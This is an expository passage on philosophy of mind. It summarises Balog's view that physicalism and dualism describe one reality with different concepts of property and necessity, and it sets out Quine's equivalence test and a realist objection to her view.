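She suggests that this is because physicalism and dualism are both true and describe one reality with different concepts of a property and of necessity. Dualists use "property" so that a perfect reasoner could always discover that two concepts refer to the same property, if each concept has a single intension. Nobody could discover by reasoning that pain is B, so dualists count two properties and connect them with a law. Physicalists use "property" for whatever plays a part in causes and effects. Since pain and B always work together, physicalists count one property and say that the connection is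 necessary.

Balog compares the dispute between physicalism and dualism with cases from science. W. V. Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new theory seems to contradict the old one, but it makes the same predictions, and swapping the words back makes the two equivalent. Quine counted them as a single theory. Physicalism and dualism do not pass his test, because no exchange of words turns "a law connects pain with B" into "pain is necessarily B". Balog thinks they are equivalent in a deeper way. People who disagree about whether today is twice as hot as yesterday may be using different temperature scales, and can settle it by describing the weather in terms they share. Physicalists and dualists lack a more basic shared description, which she thinks is why their dispute seems so mysterious.

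Her proposal covers only dualists who accept both causal closure and overdetermination. She thinks interactionism, Russellian monism and several other views are false. The proposal also depends on the two remaining views being equally good, which she assumes for the sake of argument. Someone who thinks the causal argument or the behaviour of zombies gives physicalism even a slight advantage has less reason to accept it.

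Realists raise the more basic objection that a question can have an answer even if nobody could find it. Two interpretations of quantum mechanics might make all the same predictions and still disagree about what exists, and most philosophers would say they cannot both be right. Similarly, after creating all the physical facts, God either would or would not have needed to do something more to create pain. Balog has to say that this question has no single answer until we choose a concept of necessity. She accepts that people can reasonably disagree with her, but thinks nothing we know rules her view out.
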